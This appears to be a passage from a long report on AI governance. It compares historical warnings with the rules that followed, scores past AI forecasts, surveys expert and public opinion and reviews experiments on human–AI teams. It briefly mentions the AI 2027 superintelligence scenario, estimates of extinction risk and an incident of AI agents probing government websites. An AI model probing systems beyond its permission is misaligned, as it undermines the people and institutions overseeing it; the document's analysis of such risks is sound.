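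COVID-19 appeared about two months later. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more deaths per head than most rich countries, while New Zealand had recorded only about 50 deaths in total. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology and Infection*, found no correlation between countries' scores and their death rates. But high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable to the virus, and to count their deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths.

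A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, also adjusted for age but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and deaths. It did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. All of these findings are correlations, so they can't show how many people preparation saved.

The index probably measured something real, but it measured governance capacity better than the willingness to use it. Even in the index, the United States scored low on access to healthcare and public confidence in government. South Korea is a better example of preparation that worked. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its laws to let officials approve new tests in an emergency, and in 2020 it was testing widely within weeks.

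### From warning to rule

These intervals run from a prominent early warning to the first important binding rule that followed.

| Case | Warning | Rule | Interval | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' request to the Academy, summer 1973 | NIH conditions for funding, June 1976 | 3 years | Scientists paused the riskiest experiments |
| Ozone layer | Molina and Rowland, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | The Antarctic hole opened |
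| Nuclear testing | Franck Report, June 1945 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 18 years | Three more countries tested bombs |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Franck Report, June 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years | China also tested a bomb |
| Year-2000 fault | Bemer, 1971 | Order to federal agencies, February 1998 | 27 years | Programmers kept using two-digit years |
| Pandemics | Global Health Security Index, October 2019 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted May 2025 | 5.6 years | COVID-19 killed millions |

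The starting dates are debatable. Counting from Szilárd's patent would add 11 years to both nuclear intervals, and counting from Pollack's objection would add two years to the recombinant DNA interval. Pandemic warnings go back much further than 2019, and countries already had binding duties under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which many had failed to meet. The 2025 agreement binds only countries that ratify it, and its negotiators postponed an annex on sharing pathogens.

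The quickest rule needed neither a treaty nor a new national law, because the NIH could attach conditions to its own grants. Whether a rule arrives before the harm matters more than how long it takes. The year-2000 order came in time even though it took the longest, while the pandemic agreement took less than six years and was too late for COVID-19.

### Why successful prevention looks needless

A disaster may fail to happen because a precaution worked or because the danger was never real. Suppose that in 1999 an official saw a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause serious failures, and thought repairs had a 95% chance of preventing them. After a New Year without serious failures, the official's estimate that the danger had been real should fall only to about 49%. The lack of failures was almost no evidence either way, although many people took it as proof that the experts had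 exaggerated.

Better evidence comes from comparing people who took precautions with people who didn't, as Quiggin tried to do, or from studying the danger directly. Biologists learned that most recombinant bacteria were harmless by working with them under containment. Atmospheric scientists could measure chlorine and calculate what more of it would have done. A government that wants to know whether its precautions are worthwhile should plan from the beginning to compare people who take them with people who don't. Otherwise, precautions that succeed will look like waste, and the next official will find it harder to fund them.

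The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. Organisers of later meetings cite Asilomar because it produced an agreement, whereas hardly anyone writes about an ignored warning that turned out to be wrong. Suppose societies respond well to a quarter of serious warnings. If historians record 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, half of the recorded cases will be successes. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* began with one known example of scientists calling a moratorium until they could meet to settle the issues, and ended with at least two and several other contenders, which is too few to tell how often the method works.

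The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because people remember disasters but seldom write about hazards that engineers quietly removed. Like Pinker's measures of wellbeing, it leaves out any catastrophe that nobody survived to record. Five cases chosen for their fame can show which mechanisms are possible, but not how likely people are to manage AI well.

### How AI compares

Several earlier technologies were easier to govern because they had few producers. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and Cernea Clark notes that only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments under debate in 1975. Frontier AI also has few developers and one dominant chipmaker, TSMC. But released weights and better algorithms soon spread each capability, so governments have to deal with only a few producers of the newest capability but many producers of older ones.

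People couldn't see the harm from CFCs until scientists mapped the ozone hole. The map gave every government the same evidence, though it didn't show that a particular spray can had hurt a particular person. Evidence about AI is more scattered. People can see an incident such as OpenAI's agents probing government websites, but they can reasonably disagree about whether it is a warning of something worse or an ordinary engineering fault. Much of the evidence also belongs to the AI companies, whereas any country could measure ozone.

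Cheap substitutes did much to make the ozone treaty possible, but AI has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and a repaired program does the same job as before. With AI, as with nuclear weapons, the abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. Customers pay for systems that can find flaws in software or work for days without supervision. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but a developer who gave up general ability altogether would lose most of the expected profit.

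The nuclear test ban is the most useful precedent for verification. Governments agreed to ban the tests they could detect and left underground tests legal. An AI treaty could likewise begin by banning very large training runs. The history of underground testing suggests that developers would then put more effort into smaller runs and better algorithms, which inspectors can hardly detect. A partial ban might still be worth having, as the test ban was for reducing fallout, but it would slow AI less than the size of the banned runs suggests.

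Recombinant DNA researchers also had a common funder. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no agency can halt their research by withholding a grant. Governments have some other leverage, such as liability law and their own purchases of AI. The prospect of liability did much to focus the participants' attention at Asilomar.

Grace's 2015 comparison found two other important differences. AI researchers were rarely leading the effort to reduce AI risks, and the dangers seemed at least 15 years away. Both have changed, as Amodei's call to pace the frontier and OpenAI's pause in training show. In these respects AI has become more like recombinant DNA in 1974, but the scale still differs. Berg asked his colleagues, who had no shareholders, to defer a few types of experiment for some months.

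Who takes part may matter as much as the rules. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) use the history of biotechnology to criticise the Asilomar AI principles. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, drew up those principles at a meeting in the same place in 2017. The residents of Cambridge, who had no training in molecular biology, offer an alternative. After hearing evidence for months, they endorsed the research under rules much like the experts', and they had the authority of a city council behind them.

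The pace at which AI changes may be the hardest difference to overcome. A CFC molecule behaved the same way in 1987 as in 1974, so evidence about it accumulated while diplomats negotiated. In contrast, evidence about an AI model from 2023 is a poor guide to one from 2026. Rules for AI would therefore need a quick way to change. The Montreal Protocol has one, because its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty each time.

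## How well people and institutions foresee AI

Even rules that can change quickly take months to write, so the people writing them need some idea of what AI will be able to do when the rules take effect. Forecasters have been giving dates and probabilities for AI progress long enough for researchers to check many of these forecasts against what happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

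Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supplies a real example. The AI Digest, a website, asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were during 2025. All three of these increases happened:

| Rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 0.30 | 1 | 0.49 |
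| Autonomy, from low to medium | 0.65 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.26 |

The median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from forecasts about weapons, because many forecasters doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. However, three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI decided the outcomes.

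A good score also means little if the questions were easy, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the useful comparison is therefore between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### What Tetlock found

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts on average did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

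Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The project identified a small group of "superforecasters" who stayed unusually accurate from year to year. It also found that training in probability and working in teams improved accuracy. Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year.

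Forecasts over longer periods have been less accurate. In Tetlock's earlier study, expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In 2023 he and his colleagues scored forecasts of up to 25 years and found that specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. How far ahead people can predict therefore depends on the subject.

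Nobody has shown comparable skill at long-range forecasting of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI because it hasn't arrived. But they do have a track record on earlier steps toward it.

### Bentley's separate machines

Peter Bentley's paper in his 2018 collection with colleagues is a useful test of foresight because he said plainly what would not happen. He argued that AI would remain a set of specialised solutions because each kind of problem needs its own purpose-built structure. He wrote that no AI on the planet could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan an investment strategy.

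He cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that no algorithm outperforms all others on every problem. The theorem is correct, but it covers all mathematically possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The problems people want solved have a lot in common, so one method can do well on many of them.

Developers now train large general-purpose models and sell them for programming, mathematics, translation and much else. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on quite different tests are correlated, perhaps because the tests measure a shared ability. Bentley's argument gave little reason to expect a model good at mathematics to also be good at operating a computer.

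Bentley's argument about testing was stronger. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values has ten cases to check, but a system that uses 100 such features has 10^100. He expected the need for exhaustive testing to slow AI down. Instead, companies released models after testing a minute fraction of what users might ask of them. The difficulty he identified was real, but it has reduced AI's reliability more than it has slowed progress.

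Bentley also warned that forecasts, even by leading experts, are almost always completely wrong. He cited Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, who predicted in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. This is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts, including forecasts that something won't happen.

### A year that forecasters could check

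The AI Digest survey also asked about test scores, company revenue and public concern at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
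| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting levels were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to about 72% and on FrontierMath to 24%, so the forecasts for those tests predicted smaller gains than they appear to.

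The AI Digest recruited the forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The forecasters still underestimated AI revenue by almost half, partly because they started from an outdated revenue figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even a forecaster who knew the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

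The forecasters overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so one year of results did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

These forecasters predicted AI systems' test scores fairly well but were less reliable about AI's effects outside the laboratory. This is awkward for governments, because most laws have to deal with those effects.

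### A panel that progress overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs a larger and more regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. At the start, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered. FRI asks new questions every month and repeats some to see whether people change their minds.

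In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts how well AI models would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters had done on three earlier tests.

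The median expert had expected the best model to take five years to match GPT-5.2's score. The miss was smaller than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

The panel's next miss came even sooner. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That passed the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes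 of the experts' with more than seven months left in the year.

The same panel expects AGI much later than the heads of AI companies do. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel did agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

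It is easy to miss that the 2050 date applies only if it happens at all. With an 80% chance that it does, and an even chance of 2050 or earlier in that case, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had blurred this distinction when it reported an earlier question. FRI then corrected the texts involved, including *Introducing LEAP*.

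Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows. A quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

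### When reality ran slower

Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

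AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the first year of the group's own scenario and estimates that progress on its numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

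At 65% of the predicted pace, full automation of coding would come about 32 months after publication instead of 21, in late 2027 rather than at the start of that year. Superintelligence would come in mid-2029 rather than at the end of 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed the dates back by up to another year.

The 65% figure depends on how they averaged. They gave each category of prediction equal weight because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but slightly faster than in the model the graph was supposed to represent. They deserve credit for publishing these mistakes, although an outside grader would be more convincing.

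Kokotajlo's earlier predictions also erred in both directions. In 2021 he predicted how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right. But he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

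A single wrong assumption can spoil an otherwise careful forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model of when AI might become transformative. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted the growth in spending and computing fairly well. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

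Some prominent predictions have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but none did. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

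Forecast dates for AGI have also moved back and forth. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved them slightly earlier again. In the spring of 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive around 2026. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028.

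A forecast date can move later even if progress hasn't slowed. A median has to move if time passes without the event happening, and the people forecasting on a public site change from year to year. The Metaculus question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a 1984 video game, so developers could build a very capable system that doesn't meet its terms.

FRI's experts were too cautious about test scores, while several people close to the industry gave dates that were too early for machines that match or surpass human beings. The record therefore doesn't support a simple correction such as "expect everything sooner". A government could plan for a range of dates, perhaps by listing the measures it would need if AGI came by 2030 and those it would need if AGI came in 2050, and start with the measures on both lists.

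### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

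The survey asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The 12-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggests that the earlier answers rested on little evidence, although ChatGPT's release had given researchers good reason to revise them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had reported that a different group of experts expected an even chance around 2040 to 2050.

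The wording of the question makes more difference than any of these shifts. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, the answer was 2042, but when it asked about every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the researchers don't know why they are 56 years apart. An official who saw only one of these dates could conclude either that the matter was urgent or that it could wait for decades.

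The most quoted question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%. The lower quartile was 1% and the upper was 25%, and Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. But even a 1% risk is higher than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

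These answers can't show that the true risk is 10%. They are personal judgements of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and experts who read the same papers and surveys don't form their opinions independently. Language models also tend to give 10%, probably in part because their training data include such surveys. Nor does a low estimate show that rules are unnecessary, because some optimists may be assuming that governments will step in, as a reader of Hanania's essay noted.

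Forecasts can also be checked for consistency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but probably few of the experts had worked it out.

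Despite concern about the risk, AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, 29% with the current pace and 34% with slower progress. But 72% wanted more safety research.

More recent surveys suggest that support for slowing down may have grown, but they are smaller or less well documented. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. The second figure also counts researchers who favoured stopping,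 so the two don't necessarily conflict.

In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. They may have disagreed more about what "AGI" means than about AI itself.

### What the public believes

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll, taken shortly after a series of warnings from people in the industry, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome.

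The public also tends to favour regulation. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But at the end of 2025, fewer than one American in a hundred named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, so a politician who ignored AI would have had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

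Experts are more likely than the public to expect AI to amplify human intelligence. In FRI's 2026 survey, 73% of experts expected AI to improve Americans' ability to solve problems over 20 years, compared with 49% of the public. For difficult decisions, the figures were 58% and 37%. The survey measures opinions, so trials are needed to show which group is right.

### Offices that look ahead

Some governments have public bodies that work to anticipate developments and prepare for them, rather than leaving this to outside forecasters. This organised work is called institutional foresight, and three such bodies approach it quite differently.

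Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members are all sitting legislators. The government submits a report on long-term questions once each parliamentary term, and the committee replies. The committee also chooses its own subjects but seldom handles bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who studied the committee in 2020, found that it helped legislators think about the long term but had little direct influence on laws.

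Singapore put its Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, in the Prime Minister's Office. Its staff look for early signs of change, write scenarios and train officials in other ministries. Working close to power helps them get a hearing, but probably makes it harder for them to criticise the government.

Members of the European Parliament can ask its Scientific Foresight Unit to examine a subject, as Giménez Barbat did before the 2017 workshop. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) later described the purpose as making room to observe, debate and, where necessary, prepare responses. The four panellists could argue as they liked, so legislators got a good view of the disagreement but no probabilities to score later.

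The unit did take a position in March 2019, when *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019) described self-replicating robots with extreme implications for humanity as speculative, unlikely and centuries away. Boucher reasonably wanted people to be more specific about which kind of AI they were debating. But his contrast between remote fantasies and tools such as cancer diagnosis left little room for general-purpose models, which would be neither. His next study, *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), covered both current and speculative techniques and set out a wide range of policy options.

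European lawmakers similarly overlooked general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, which suited the specialised products Bentley had described. Legislators later had to add rules for models with no single purpose.

Foresight offices are hard to evaluate because scenarios without probabilities can't be given Brier scores, and no one can observe how Singapore would have fared without its foresight centre. Evaluators therefore mostly ask officials whether they use the work. In 2021 the School of International Futures, a British non-profit, reviewed foresight in eight countries for the British government and emphasised sustained support from senior leaders and close links to decisions. Those conditions seem sensible, but the review couldn't show how many bad decisions they had prevented.

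A well-prepared government can also overlook a risk within its own borders. After SARS in 2003, Singapore planned for another epidemic, and it kept deaths from COVID-19 low. But most of its infections in 2020 were among migrant workers living in crowded dormitories.

### Why a correct warning may change nothing

Voters give politicians little reason to act on warnings. In a 2009 study of American spending on natural disasters, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

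False alarms make this worse. Suppose an office issues 20 warnings a year, each with a 10% chance of being right. Responding to a warning costs $10 million and prevents $300 million of harm if the danger is real. Responding to all 20 costs $200 million and prevents $600 million of harm on average, so it's well worth doing. But in a typical year, 18 of the responses turn out to have been unnecessary, and the two that work may look unnecessary too, as the year-2000 repairs did.

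A warning can also reach the right people without anyone being made responsible for acting on it. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not adequately prepared. Officials had still not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would give someone that job. For example, an agency that saw FRI's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 could have named an official to review its testing rules once a model passed three hours. That review would have begun in May.

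## Experiments on AI-assisted judgement, deliberation and safety research

An official reviewing an agency's testing rules could ask an AI system for help. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether such help works, because researchers decide who gets it and can compare those people with others who don't. But a finding about GPT-4 may not hold for a model released three years later, so it matters which AI each experiment used.

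### Two standards for a human–AI team

Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the same person alone. Synergy is a more demanding standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. An agency that must leave every decision to an official mainly needs augmentation. If the agency could let the AI decide alone, only synergy would justify keeping the official involved for the sake of accuracy.

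*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Both report Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

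| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.53 puts the average person with AI at the 70th percentile of people without it. An effect of −0.35 puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of scores for whichever partner was better alone. Generative AI helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member.

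The evidence for augmentation is stronger than the evidence against synergy, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The experiments also varied greatly, and the AI agents that compiled the data may have made mistakes that the small human checks missed.

One likely reason for the losses is that people don't know when to trust the AI. In an experiment that the 2024 analysis describes, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. When participants identified birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

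If human and AI mistakes had been independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants came close to that limit on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better by always following the AI.

The same pattern appeared across the 2024 analysis. Teams outperformed both partners when the human was the better one (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The common safeguard of having a person approve each AI decision may therefore reduce accuracy more as AI improves. It can still be worth having, because average scores are a poor guide to rare, disastrous errors and someone has to be accountable for each decision.

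Splitting the work between people and AI may be better than having people check all of it. The 2026 analysis found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this doesn't prove the split was the cause. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that in fact-checking, using the AI's rating where it was confident and a majority vote of human raters elsewhere was about 3% more accurate than using the AI alone. Showing raters everything the AI produced made them less accurate.

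People may also learn when to trust an AI if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 370 results in the 2024 analysis and found that such feedback, together with explanations from the AI, was a promising way to improve human–AI teams. Officials who govern AI may wait years for this feedback or never get it.

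### What people can do afterwards

Most of these experiments measured how people performed while they had the AI. In the 2025 paper *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also tested people without the AI. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in the autumn of 2023. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints their teachers had helped to design, and the rest had only their books and notes.

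During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. The students who had used the chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less.

This matters for correcting errors, because an agency can't check an AI system's work if its staff have never learned to do that work. The experiment covered only four sessions at one school. Experienced inspectors already have the skills these teenagers were trying to learn, so it is better evidence about training new inspectors than about helping experienced ones. The tutor's results are encouraging, since the same model did much less harm when it gave hints instead of answers.

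### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because the answers are unknown during the experiment but can be checked later. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Two groups could consult an AI assistant of the GPT-4 generation. One group's assistant had instructions describing the habits of superforecasters, while the other's was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

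Both assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Oddly, deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice. This was partly due to one unusual question, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People may have used the bad assistant for information and ignored its confidence, but six questions are too few to tell. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether using the same assistant would harm group judgement by leading people to make the same mistakes, and found no consistent sign that it did.

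*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with newer models. It compared 12 three-person teams without AI with 14 teams that each had one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. The teams forecast economic, business and international events between November 2025 and January 2026. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used the model to check their own guess, and others worked through the problem with it.

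The paper concludes that the forecasters' own abilities, but not the models' test scores, predicted success. That is plausible, but with only three or four teams per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between models. The participants also chose how to use the AI, so the experiment can't show that copying the best users would help anyone else.

### The Metaculus Cup of 2026

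Until recently, AI systems that forecast without human help were clearly behind skilled people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus. The bots trailed by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 (95% interval 1 to 22) and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (95% interval 11 to 29), with no sign that they were catching up.

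In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) still ranked human forecasters ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass the site's ordinary users by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

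The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He still changed his mind about AI because of how much research it can do. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board.

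A comparison with superforecasters is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences between questions asked over two years. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, noted that the questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are reasonable.

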